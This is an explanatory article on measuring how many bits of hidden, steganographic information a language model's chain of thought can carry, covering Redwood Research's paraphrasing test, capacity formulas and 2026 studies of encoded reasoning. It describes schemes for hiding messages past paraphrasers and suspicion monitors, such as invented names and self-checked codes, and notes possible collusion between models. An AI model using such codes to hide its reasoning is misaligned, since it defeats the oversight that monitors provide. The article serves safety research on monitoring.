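# Measuring the hidden information capacity of a model's chain of thought

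## What hidden information in reasoning text is, and how it is counted in bits

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a large language model writes before its answer and reads back as it continues. On a maths problem, it might include equations, wrong turns and second checks. Developers and safety researchers read traces to learn how a model reached its answer and to catch any harmful plans. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) explain why this can work in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. When a task is too long for the model to do without writing anything down, and some line of reasoning doesn't appear in the trace, that is evidence that the model did not carry it out. This inference fails if the text can carry reasoning that its readers miss.

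The surface meaning of a text is what a competent reader learns from it without a secret code. Hidden information is anything else in the text that some reader can use. The most important reader here is the model itself, as it generates text a few hundred words later.

### How a trace can store a hidden value

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question $X$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole trace $C$ of $L$ tokens is therefore a product,

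$$P(C \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(c_t \mid X, c_{<t}),$$

and the answer $Y$ then follows with probability $P(Y \mid X, C)$. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, use the same two-stage description for models that reason before they write a program.

Each of these computations, called a forward pass, runs through a fixed number of layers. A result that appears only in the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token as input. This is why writing things down helps a model, and why a secret code in the writing would help too. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, a paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) estimate that a model with such a code could hide a line of thought as long as the number of layers times the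 number of tokens, while a model without one is limited to the number of layers before it must write something readable.

The code can be very simple. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* gives the example of a model that has to list some facts halfway through a trace, where a bulleted list and a numbered list would serve equally well. The model uses bullets if an intermediate result came out one way and numbers if it came out the other. Later in the trace it recovers the result from the style of the list, while a human reader sees only a list.

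Roger and Greenblatt built a working example with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. The model had to answer political questions in line with the user's views, but the user's biography gave only a birth year and an opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age. To infer whether the user was liberal or conservative, the model first had to work out the election year. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples) to open its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for one election year, and to write no other reasoning. Its answers matched the user's politics 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that answered directly. A control model that opened with a random choice from the same 18 sentences did no better than the direct one, so the extra words alone did not cause the improvement. In two of the six training runs, the model never learned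 to use this code of sentences for years accurately.

### Encoded reasoning and its neighbours

Encoded reasoning is reasoning text that conveys its steps through conventions other than the ordinary meaning of the words. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of these conventions, including a codebook that maps arithmetic operations to harmless function words, and rules that encode digits in punctuation, spacing or capital letters. The resulting text may look strange or perfectly normal.

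Steganography is hiding a message in text that looks innocuous. In steganographic messaging, a model hides something it already has, such as a row of numbers from its instructions, without computing anything from it. In steganographic reasoning, the model computes step by step through text that seems to be about another subject, reading back each hidden value to work out the next. Usage of these terms varies. Roger and Greenblatt use "encoded reasoning" only for concealed reasoning, while *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) treats "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning as synonyms. Schulz and colleagues rightly distinguish steganographic messaging from steganographic reasoning, because a model that easily hides a given message may still fail to compute through one.

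A trace can also be unreliable because it misstates the model's reasons. Liu and colleagues produced this on purpose by putting the correct answer into the question and training a model to write out the full derivation anyway. Such a derivation gives a false account of where the answer came from, but it contains no message to decode, and rewording it should change nothing.

A model may also do its computing inside the network while it writes irrelevant text. Every token, whatever its content, gives the model another forward pass, which it can use for work that does not appear in the text. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues (2024) in which trained models maintained their performance with meaningless dots in place of reasoning. For their own version, they trained a model on borrowed traces, pairing questions about binary strings with reasoning about calendar dates.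 They call such models, deliberately trained to show a known fault, "model organisms" and use them to check whether a test detects the fault. A trace of dots or dates defeats a monitor as thoroughly as a code would, but the information is in the network's internal activity rather than the text, so counting bits in the text will not detect it.

### Four quantities from information theory

All such counts are in bits. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives the example of a relay with two stable positions, which stores one bit. $N$ relays have $2^N$ possible states, so they store $N$ bits. A free choice between bullets and numbers in a list can also hold one bit, so ten such choices could hold ten bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 messages. A choice among the 18 opening sentences could hold at most $\log_2 18$, or about 4.2 bits.

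**Entropy** extends the count to options that are not equally likely:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

If a model uses bullets for half its lists and numbers for the other half, the choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If it uses bullets nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. A code that keeps this nine-in-ten frequency to avoid detection can hide at most 0.47 bits in each list on average.

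**Mutual information** is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a hidden message $M$ and the text $T$ that reaches the reader,

$$I(M;T) = H(M) - H(M \mid T).$$

Let $M$ be one bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let a paraphraser (a second model that rewrites the trace in other words while keeping its surface meaning) switch the list style one time in ten. The reader is then wrong one time in ten, and the text carries $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits about the message. If the paraphraser switches the style at random half the time, the text carries 0 bits. If it switches the style every time, a reader who knows this can reverse the code, so even a thorough rewrite can leave the whole bit in the text.

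**Capacity** is the largest mutual information that any way of using the channel can achieve. For the paraphraser that switches the style of one list in ten, it is 0.53 bits per list, which a writer reaches by using both styles equally often. With suitable error correction, a very long text can carry about 53 reliable bits per hundred lists. A writer who uses one style nine times in ten gets only 0.21 bits per list through the same paraphraser.

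Nobody can compute this maximum for real prose, because that would mean searching through every possible code. The maximum also depends on how much the text can be distorted without anyone noticing, as the 2025 forum post *how dangerous is encoded reasoning* points out. Researchers therefore report how many bits they managed to decode per kilobyte, word, token or answer. The same post cites figures from about one bit per token, for schemes where nobody tampers with the text, down to 3 bits in 8,000 tokens, for a scheme built to survive tampering. Such a count is a lower bound on the capacity, and can be treated as an upper bound only by assuming that no better scheme exists.

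### Two ceilings on what a text can hold

One ceiling needs no experiment. A text of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ is one of $V^L$ possible texts, so it can hold at most

$$L \log_2 V \text{ bits.}$$

For 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the upper bound is about 2,990 bits. Jin and colleagues apply the same bound to what a trace can convey about an answer. They put the length of free-form reflective reasoning at roughly 2,000 to 7,000 tokens, and at the upper end the bound passes 100,000 bits. The bound is very loose, because a text could reach it only if every sequence of tokens were equally likely, and nearly all sequences are gibberish.

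A tighter upper limit is the entropy of the model's own choices. Most tokens in an ordinary sentence are nearly determined by the preceding text, so only the remaining tokens can carry hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt measured this entropy for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, on AQUA-RAT, a set of maths questions that invite written working. They calculated the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token at each position, summed these values over the answer, and averaged the sums over the questions. An average answer of 807 bytes had about 521 bits of entropy, or roughly 650 bits per KB. On AlpacaEval, a set of varied everyday instructions, the average was 783 bits in 1,274 bytes, which is slightly fewer bits per KB. At about four characters per token, 807 bytes is about 200 tokens, so the measured entropy is about one-sixth of the 2,990 bits.

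These are measurements from 2023 on a model with 7 billion parameters, and there is no reason to expect the same density from current systems. Even for that model the figure needs careful reading. It counts all of the model's freedom, including the choice of what to say. If $S$ stands for the surface meaning, which the text determines, the entropy splits in two:

$$H(C \mid X) = H(S \mid X) + H(C \mid X, S).$$

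The last term measures the freedom that remains in wording, order and layout once the meaning is fixed. A paraphraser is meant to reduce this term. The terms don't separate cleanly, though, because some choices of content are also arbitrary. Roger and Greenblatt mention the example a writer picks to illustrate an abstract idea, and the particular large prime number used in cryptographic code. Both are part of the surface meaning and could hold a message, and a paraphraser may not be able to replace either.

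The measurement also describes a model that is hiding nothing. It puts an upper limit on how much an imitator could hide in text with the same statistics as Llama's ordinary answers. A model that had learned to mark each intermediate result with a fixed phrase would choose that phrase with near certainty for a given question, so its entropy would be lower. Low entropy in a suspect model therefore doesn't show that its text is free of hidden information.

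### Carrying, using and relying

Experiments on hidden information measure three different things, and much disagreement about their results comes from mixing them up.

A text's capacity is how much hidden information it could carry, and the direct test is to hide a known message in it and check what can be recovered. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, sequences of eight single digits to embed in innocuous text, and it got every sequence exactly right. A decimal digit is worth about 3.3 bits, so each text held up to 27 bits. Karpov concludes that models struggle with steganographic reasoning because they have to reason and encode at the same time, not because the text has too little capacity.

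How much a given reader can use is another matter, and Shannon's quantities do not capture it. Jin and colleagues describe the value of a trace by the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C).$$

When $Y$ is the single correct answer to a sum, the question $X$ determines it, so $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero and the trace contributes zero bits, however much it helps a model get the sum right. Entropy assumes a reader with unlimited time to compute. Anwar and colleagues instead use usable information, which is how much a text improves the predictions or decisions of readers with limited computation. They give the example of an encrypted text, which can hold everything the plain text held but be almost useless to a reader without the key.

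Reliance is how far the model's answer depends on some property of its trace. To measure it, an experimenter changes that property and checks how the answer changes. Liu and colleagues compare the probability of the model's original answer after its original trace with the probability of that answer after they delete the trace, reword it or replace it with an irrelevant one. If the wording contains no information that the model needs, the answer should be about as likely after a reworded trace as after the original.

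A low value for one of these quantities is weak evidence about the others. A model may rely little on a text that is full of hidden values. Schulz and colleagues note that a transformer (the standard design for language models) can add up a series of numbers modulo 3 internally, without reading intermediate totals back, so a perfect hidden record of the running total may play no part in the answer. A model can also rely heavily on a text with low capacity, since a single bit is enough to decide between "liberal" and "conservative". Even at 3 bits per KB, the limit that Roger and Greenblatt report for their schemes after paraphrasing, a 10 KB trace would have room for 30 such decisions. If a monitor gets nothing from a text, that shows only that the monitor cannot read it, and the model that wrote the text may still depend on every word.

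Any of these tests can produce a false negative, meaning it finds no hidden information when there is some. The paraphraser that always swaps bullets and numbers can cause one, and Anthropic raises the same concern about paraphrases that change the syntax reversibly. To reduce the risk, Anthropic's researchers had the paraphrasing model sample its wording at random and follow standardisation rules. A capacity test can also miss hidden information if the people who design it think of weaker codes than the model uses.

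The opposite mistake comes mostly from the off-distribution effect, where performance falls because the edited text is unlike the text the model is used to, even though the edit removed no information the model needed. In an exploratory experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked a model to break its reasoning into blocks, without paraphrasing any of them, and its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, dropped by 7%. If they had also paraphrased each block and compared the score with that of ordinary reasoning, they could have wrongly concluded from that drop that paraphrasing had destroyed a code.

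## Random messages hidden in answers: the Redwood Research capacity test

In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt measured how many bits of hidden information survive when a second model rewords a text. They planted random messages in a model's answers, ran the answers through a paraphraser and counted how many messages a decoder could still read. They concluded that it would be very difficult for a model to get more than 3 bits per KB past a good paraphraser.

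### Why they planted random messages

Their demonstration with 18 opening sentences could not measure capacity in this way. It showed that a hidden value can help a model, but the researchers wrote the code and taught it to the model with 2,000 examples. The limit of 4.2 bits comes from the number of elections in their data, not from how much GPT-3.5-Turbo could hide. The task needed only one bit, since the model only had to know whether a liberal or a conservative won the election. The success rate includes the two failed training runs, so it depends on how well the training went as well as on how much the text can hold.

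Roger and Greenblatt expected encoded reasoning to be hard to train into the models of the time, and they thought a trained model might miss codes that a later one would find. They therefore measured capacity without training, by building the strongest codes they could as ordinary programs that could call language models any number of times.

The messages are random so that a decoder cannot infer them from the question. In the demonstration, the election year follows from the user's biography, so a capable decoder could work it out without reading the opening sentence. If a decoder recovers a random string of bits more often than chance would predict, the information must have come through the answer.

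### The four steps

1. The encoder receives a question $Q$ and a random message $M$ of $n$ bits, and writes an answer $A_1 = E(Q, M)$ with the message hidden in it.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer as $A_2 = P(Q, A_1)$, trying to keep the useful content and lose everything else.
3. The decoder, which knows the code, reads the paraphrase and guesses the message, $\hat{M} = D(Q, A_2)$.
4. A judge scores the quality of both $A_1$ and $A_2$.

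The scores show whether the code or the paraphraser makes the answers worse. This matters because training would remove a code that made a model's answers noticeably worse, and nobody would use a paraphraser that ruined them.

The questions were 254 maths problems from AQUA-RAT and 256 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer from another model. For the maths problems, it judged how good the working looked. The researchers ignored whether the final answer was correct, because a final answer is too easy to paraphrase.

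Redwood Research tested six schemes for hiding random messages in a model's answers. Two came from watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's word choices so that a program can later recognise the text, and these ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The other four used instructions to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. In one, the model hid 4 bits by picking its opening sentence from a list of 16. In another, it hid 6 bits by stating a number between 0 and 63. The last two hid 30 bits each, one in invented names and acronyms and the other by whatever method the model came up with.

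GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answers in two ways. In the plain version, it had to keep all the information in the answer. In the context-aware version, it was also given the question and had to keep only what was relevant to it. GPT-4 wrote the answers in most of the experiments, so the paraphraser was weaker than the writer. This was deliberate, because a paraphraser that can read a code may preserve it, and the hope is that a weaker model can't read it.

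A developer could also train the paraphraser after fixing the suspected model's weights. Roger and Greenblatt therefore left out codes that work by tricking a particular paraphraser, reasoning that training would fix such weaknesses, but they did not train any paraphrasers themselves.

### From a success rate to bits

The main measurement is $f$, the share of messages that the decoder recovers perfectly. To convert it to bits, the researchers assumed that the channel either delivers the whole message or scrambles it completely, so that all $2^n - 1$ wrong messages are equally likely. This gives

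$$C = n - h(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n - 1),$$

where $h(f)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $f$ and $1-f$. The reader starts with $n$ bits of uncertainty about the message. After the decoder's guess, $h(f)$ bits remain about whether the guess is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other message it was if the guess is wrong. $C$ is therefore the mutual information between $M$ and $\hat{M}$. Roger and Greenblatt call it the capacity, though it measures only what one particular code gets through.

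For the 16 opening sentences, $n = 4$. A decoder that guesses blindly is right one time in sixteen, so $f = 1/16$, the remaining uncertainty is the full 4 bits, and $C = 0$. If the decoder is right half the time, the subtracted terms are 1 and about 1.95, and $C$ is about 1.05 bits. This is well short of half the message because the reader can't tell which guesses are wrong. With a 30-bit message and $f = 0.5$, the terms are 1 and about 15, and $C$ is about 14 bits.

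| Share decoded perfectly | 4-bit message | 30-bit message |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.05 bits | 14 bits |
| 0.9 | 3.1 bits | 26.5 bits |
| 1 | 4 bits | 30 bits |

For long messages, $C$ is close to $fn$, the average number of bits delivered per try when only perfectly delivered messages count. A blind guess would get a 4-bit message right one time in sixteen, but a 30-bit message only about once in a billion tries, so a success rate of one in sixteen is strong evidence of a working code only for the longer message.

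Engineers use the same formula to rate devices that let people type with brain signals. *Information Bottleneck as Optimisation Method for SSVEP-Based BCI* describes it as a special case of mutual information for a symmetric channel. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* lists its assumptions, including that all options are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. A test with random messages meets the first assumption by design. The second is doubtful for text, because a message with errors will often resemble the original.

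The formula is therefore an underestimate. For any given $f$, the reader is most uncertain when errors are spread evenly, as Robert Fano showed in the early 1950s, so $C$ is the smallest amount of information compatible with the success rate. For example, if a paraphraser flips each bit of a 30-bit message one time in ten, the whole message survives only 4% of the time, and the formula gives about 1 bit. But each message bit still carries 0.53 bits of information, for a total of 16, and a writer who added error correction could use most of them. A paraphraser that reversed every bit, like the one that always swaps bullets and numbers, would bring $C$ practically to zero without removing any information.

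Roger and Greenblatt compared two other estimates. One treats each bit as a separate channel and adds up the results. It gives the correct 16 bits in the example above, but for a 30-bit scheme that works perfectly half the time and fails completely otherwise, it gives only 5.7 bits when the true figure is 14. The other uses the number of wrong bits in each decoded message. It gives the highest values, mostly because it overfits, and it gave 0.1 bits for 256 purely random messages, where the true figure is zero. The researchers say their results aren't sensitive to the choice of method, which suggests that partly recovered messages were uncommon with these six schemes. The choice could matter for a scheme with many small errors.

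### When the decoder is at fault

A low success rate can also mean that the decoder failed to read a message that was in the text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 7,200 texts in which Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash had tried to hide short messages. They wrote a program that was given the correct message and tried a fixed list of ways to extract it. The program found the message in 168 texts where the decoder had missed it, about 7% of all failures. This is a minimum, because the program could only find patterns on its list.

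The choice of decoder can matter far more than this 7% suggests. From the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. An experimenter who had used only Claude as the decoder would have estimated the capacity as near zero. Tailor and colleagues conclude that a fall in recovery after a countermeasure doesn't show whether the countermeasure removed the message or only made it harder to read. This conclusion applies directly to paraphrasing.

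A decoder can also return the right message without decoding it correctly. The same researchers changed a single character of the hidden message in 58 texts, and Gemini still returned the original message in 44 of them. In one, it decoded "meeia molds us" as "media molds us", presumably because that phrase is more likely. Roger and Greenblatt's test avoided this error because its messages were random strings, which are all equally likely.

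### What survived the paraphraser

Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost every scheme conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer. Only the invented names and the free-form codes conveyed more than 1 bit, and these also lowered the quality of the answers most.

That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers argue that training would remove any code that made answers worse. But for the free-form codes, they had told the model to put its answer in a rigid data format, which they acknowledge lowered the quality. A model that hid messages in the same way without the format might lose less quality.

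The context-aware paraphraser removed more hidden information than the plain one, especially from schemes that inserted irrelevant details. For example, if a chatbot claims to be 43 years old in an answer about compound interest, a paraphraser instructed to keep all information will keep the claim, but one that has the question can drop it as irrelevant.

The headline figure of 3 bits per KB was converted from 2 bits per answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to the maths problems averaged 748 bytes, which gives about 2.7 bits per KB. GPT-4's answers to the same problems averaged 1,120 bytes, which would give 1.8 bits per KB. Both results are under 1% of the entropy ceiling of roughly 650 bits per KB for Llama's answers.

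The conversion also implies that hidden information grows in proportion to length, which the experiment did not test. A scheme that uses only the opening sentence hides 4 bits however long the answer is, but one that uses every paragraph might hide more in a longer answer.

### The price in quality

On AQUA-RAT, the loss of quality from paraphrasing was very small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. On AlpacaEval, the paraphrased answers scored 8% lower even when the originals contained no hidden message. A weaker model can restate the few insights in a maths solution, but the quality of an open-ended answer often depends partly on its wording.

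These scores don't rule out that a context-aware paraphraser, which knows the question, could ignore the text it is given and write its own answer. That would remove every hidden bit but also discard the stronger model's reasoning. To check, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo write its own reasoning for the AQUA-RAT problems, in one version with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The judge preferred the paraphrases to this new reasoning, and the paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage.

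One of the sample paraphrases changed the surface meaning of the original by correcting an error. The original answer to a question about playing cards multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20, while the paraphrase gave the correct product, 1/208. Silently correcting mistakes makes the text less useful to anyone who wants to know how the original model reached its answer.

### Codes in plain sight

Some conspicuous messages got through the paraphraser. One answer told a story about a girl walking home from school in a town called NNOLMH, which was the hidden message. The paraphraser kept the name because it could have been part of the story.

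Roger and Greenblatt explain with a short formula why such crude codes can succeed. Suppose that an answer contains $n$ hidden bits, and that the decoder and the paraphraser each notice the message a fraction $q$ of the time, independently of each other. The message arrives when the decoder notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the average number of bits that get through is about

$$n\,q\,(1-q).$$

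With 30 bits and $q = 0.5$, this is 7.5 bits per answer. If the paraphraser and the decoder each notice nine messages in ten, it is still 2.7 bits, and the writer can compensate for a more observant paraphraser by sending longer messages. These figures assume that the two notice messages independently. Two copies of one model would probably notice the same messages, so fewer would get past the paraphraser and still be read by the decoder. More would if the decoder knows where to look, because it will then do better than the paraphraser.

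The researchers then penalised answers that looked suspicious. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to score each answer for strings that did not help answer the question but could hold a message, and this ruled out the most blatant use of invented names. Next, they had the encoder check its own answer with the same test and, if it looked suspicious, send an ordinary answer with no message instead. This version still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspicion and only a small loss of quality.

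By the capacity formula, a 30-bit scheme that averages 2 bits delivers the complete message about 8% of the time. The paraphraser blocks the rest of the messages rather than leaving two bits in each answer. For a model that needs to pass on one short instruction and can wait, this is a much better channel than the average suggests.

### Whether 3 bits per KB is an upper bound

Roger and Greenblatt treat their result as an upper bound, provided that the schemes people build are at least as good as any a model could use. They support this assumption by noting that a program can take many steps in sequence, share a secret with the decoder beforehand and benefit from hundreds of hours of human work, whereas a model would have to find a code by itself and apply it while writing. But they also note that a model that has gone through long reinforcement learning that rewards good results might find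 irregularities in language that people would never think of using. Whether models can also compute in such a channel is a separate question.

There is some evidence that models express messages in ways their instructions did not spell out. Tailor and colleagues gave their models a rule for encoding the message but usually did not say how the result should appear in the text. In 706 of the 7,200 texts, 675 of them by Gemini, they later found the message in patterns that were in neither the instructions nor their original list of patterns to check. The same search on 1,500 texts with unrelated messages found nothing, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidence. Adding the new patterns to the list raised the share of Gemini's texts with a verified message from 42.8%, the lowest of the three models, to 71%, the highest. The models had been told to hide a message, however, and did not invent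 a code unprompted.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was good enough to paraphrase GPT-4's maths, but Roger and Greenblatt expect paraphrasing to be less effective if the gap in ability between writer and paraphraser widens. A weak model cannot replace a well-chosen example or a large prime number, and it may not recognise what it could safely change. In a program, the order of two function calls can encode one bit of hidden information, and only someone who knows the code well can tell whether swapping them would break it. The researchers suggest penalising such choices in the original text, for instance by requiring standard examples, prime numbers from a common library and strict coding rules. They did not test how well this would work for code or scientific papers.

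*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a weak paraphraser might miss important things, while a stronger one that is a copy of the suspect model might also be misaligned and collude with it. The paper also warns against paraphrasing too rarely, because a model could reason in code for a long stretch and then write the conclusion in plain words. Paraphrasing would then destroy the coded steps but preserve their result. The limit of 3 bits per KB applies only to information that passes through the paraphraser, so it restricts hidden reasoning only if paraphrasing is frequent. At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-Turbo added only 5% to the cost but about 50% to the waiting time.

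Even a perfect paraphraser has a limit, because it has to keep the meaning and the writer can choose what to mean. Let $S$ be the surface meaning of the answer. If the paraphraser works only from that meaning, then

$$I(M; A_2 \mid Q) \le H(S \mid Q).$$

In words, the paraphrase can carry no more information about the hidden message than the model can encode through its choice of meaning. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), a paper on models that communicate covertly, contains a theorem to this effect, and *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) derives the same limit from the rule that processing a text cannot add information about its source. If a question allows only one sensible answer with one sensible derivation, the limit is close to zero. If it allows 1,000 equally good answers, the limit is about 10 bits, and rewording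 the answer does not reduce it.

A defender can go further and remove some of the meaning, but this can also remove information the model needs. Anwar and colleagues tried an aggressive paraphraser on summaries of people's finances and employment, which a model then used to accept or reject each person. The paraphraser made the language vaguer and lost details such as high expenses, so the model became too willing to accept people, even when the summaries contained no code.

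Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, report codes that survive ordinary paraphrasing. Decoders recovered 30% to 86% of the messages hidden in reasoning about maths problems and 89% to 99% of those hidden in reasoning about difficult science questions. The messages averaged between 4.4 and 6.4 bits per trace. In the best case, the capacity formula gives roughly 4.3 bits per trace after paraphrasing, more than twice the 2023 figure of 2 bits per answer. This exceeds 3 bits per KB only if the trace is shorter than about 1.4 KB.

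The 3-bit figure is not an upper bound, because people have since built a better scheme than the six from 2023, and it got past a paraphraser that was the same model as the writer. The figure measures only how much those six schemes could get past GPT-3.5-Turbo. A defender who knows the code can still block many of the messages. When Zhou and May told the paraphraser which feature of the text to remove, recovery on the science questions fell by 58 to 72 percentage points, though between 20% and 41% of the messages still got through.

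## Computing inside disguised text: tests of steganographic reasoning in 2026

A random message hidden in an answer is fixed before the model starts writing, but in hidden reasoning the model has to compute most of the values as it writes. Suppose a model keeps a hidden state of 0 or 1, and a list of instructions tells it at each step to keep the state or flip it. To store the sixth state, the model has to find the fifth in the formatting of text it has already written, apply the sixth instruction, record the result in the formatting of the next word or sentence, and still write something sensible about the visible subject. To hide a given message, it only has to record the message in the formatting and write sensibly about the visible subject.

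Mistakes also do more damage in reasoning. If a model hides 24 given bits and gets each one right 95% of the time, a reader recovers about 23 of them. If it updates a running state with the same reliability, one mistake makes every later state wrong until another mistake flips it back. With an error rate $e$ per step, the state after $n$ steps is correct with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-2e)^n}{2}.$$

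For $e = 0.05$ and $n = 24$ this is 54%, barely better than a coin toss, so a channel that is good enough for sending messages can be nearly useless for reasoning.

### Three behaviours, two hidden tasks

Schulz and colleagues compared the two abilities directly. They switched off the models' ordinary reasoning and had them hide values in the visible answer, because models have so little control over their traces that a failure to hide values there might reflect only that. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes the March 2026 evidence for this lack of control. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models rules for how their traces should read, such as avoiding certain words. According to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the models followed the rules in 0.1% to about 15.4% of traces.

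In each of the main tests, the model answers an ordinary question and records the running values of a hidden task in the answer, through formatting or arbitrary choices. The model gives the final hidden value on the last line. The researchers remove this line and show the rest to a monitor, GPT-5-mini, which rates from 1 to 10 how suspicious the text looks.

This full version is the steganographic reasoning condition. In the messaging condition, the prompt supplies the values. In the encoded reasoning condition, the model computes the values but writes them openly, as a row of arbitrary code words, and has no visible task to do. If a model succeeds in both of these conditions but fails at steganographic reasoning, the difficulty lies in combining the skills they test.

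The simplest hidden task is the keep-or-flip task, which produces one bit per step. Another is a shell game, in which the model tracks a ball under one of five cups as two kinds of move rearrange them. Encoding each position takes $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Each new position adds less information than that, because only two moves are possible at each step, and from two of the five positions both moves take the ball to the same position. If both moves are equally common, a reader who knows the rules and the last position learns about 0.6 bits from the next one.

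A transformer can keep a running total internally, so Schulz and colleagues also included the shell game. A standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that a transformer of fixed size must write down the game's state once the sequence of moves is long enough. The conjecture doesn't establish that length, and a capable model might still track ten moves internally.

The researchers therefore compared the accuracy of each model's final answers with a no-reasoning baseline, which is the model's accuracy when it had to answer immediately. If the hidden record helps the model compute, its accuracy should be higher than this baseline.

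### From an accuracy to a number of bits

The first tests used only prompting. Eight frontier models received a description of the code and two worked examples, then hid ten values in the opening of an answer to a real user's question. In messaging, several combinations of model and formatting scheme were both accurate and inconspicuous. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, stored 87% of the values correctly with an average suspicion score of 1.2, about the same as ordinary text. In steganographic reasoning, models were either accurate or inconspicuous, but essentially never both. They usually stored the first few values correctly and the rest no better than chance. In the shell game, no model's steganographic reasoning beat its no-reasoning baseline. Even when models could write the code openly, only GPT-5.5 beat the baseline.

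The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to store a binary state over five steps, rewarding each correct value and deducting for suspicious text. The model learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps, and did both almost perfectly. In steganographic reasoning, its encoding accuracy (the share of hidden values that a program can decode correctly) levelled off at 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The deduction for suspicious text applied to messaging too, so it doesn't explain the difference.

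An average of 69% can correspond to very different amounts of information. If the five states are independent and equally likely, and errors are symmetric and independent, the hidden record contains

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \bigl(1 - h(a_i)\bigr) \text{ bits,}$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy at position $i$ and $h$ is the entropy of a choice between two options. If the model is right 69% of the time at every position, each position contributes about 0.11 bits and the total is about 0.5 bits. If the accuracies are 100%, 95%, 50%, 50% and 50%, the average is again 69%, but the total is about 1.7 bits. The first position contributes a full bit, the second 0.71 and the others nothing.

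| Accuracy at the five positions | Average | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| 69%, 69%, 69%, 69%, 69% | 69% | 0.5 bits |
| 100%, 95%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 69% | 1.7 bits |
| 100% at every position | 100% | 5 bits |

The actual run was close to the uneven pattern. The trained model stored the first state correctly every time and was near chance from the third state onward. The text therefore held more information than the average suggests, but this weakens the case for hidden reasoning. A model that can work out two steps internally and write down the results would produce exactly this pattern while using the text only for messaging. An even 69% over a long sequence would be harder to explain this way, because the model would need information about late states that it could not have computed internally.

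A record can contain information even when its measured accuracy is at chance level. Schulz and colleagues sometimes saw a model leave out one value and store all the later ones one place too early. A program that checks each position separately would mark about half of the later binary values correct, the same as for random guesses, although the text contains every value but one. Tailor and colleagues found a related mismatch in 294 of 2,400 texts whose encoding rules fixed the place of each hidden letter. The placement in those 294 was wrong, but a decoding model still recovered the message. An analyst should therefore test for shifted records before concluding that the later positions hold no information.

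The researchers also let the Qwen model design its own code, in case theirs did not suit it. It again learned messaging and encoded reasoning, reaching 99% and 98% accuracy over ten steps, but its accuracy in steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59%.

### What the combination costs in training

Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model has happened to produce it, so the failures above might mean that the model never found the right approach. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the model on finished examples. Schulz and colleagues wrote a program that inserted correct hidden records into answers to maths problems. They trained six models on the results and counted the training steps until a model stored 95% of nine hidden values correctly. The two hidden tasks were the shell game and a running total modulo 3, which has three possible states.

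| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
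| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

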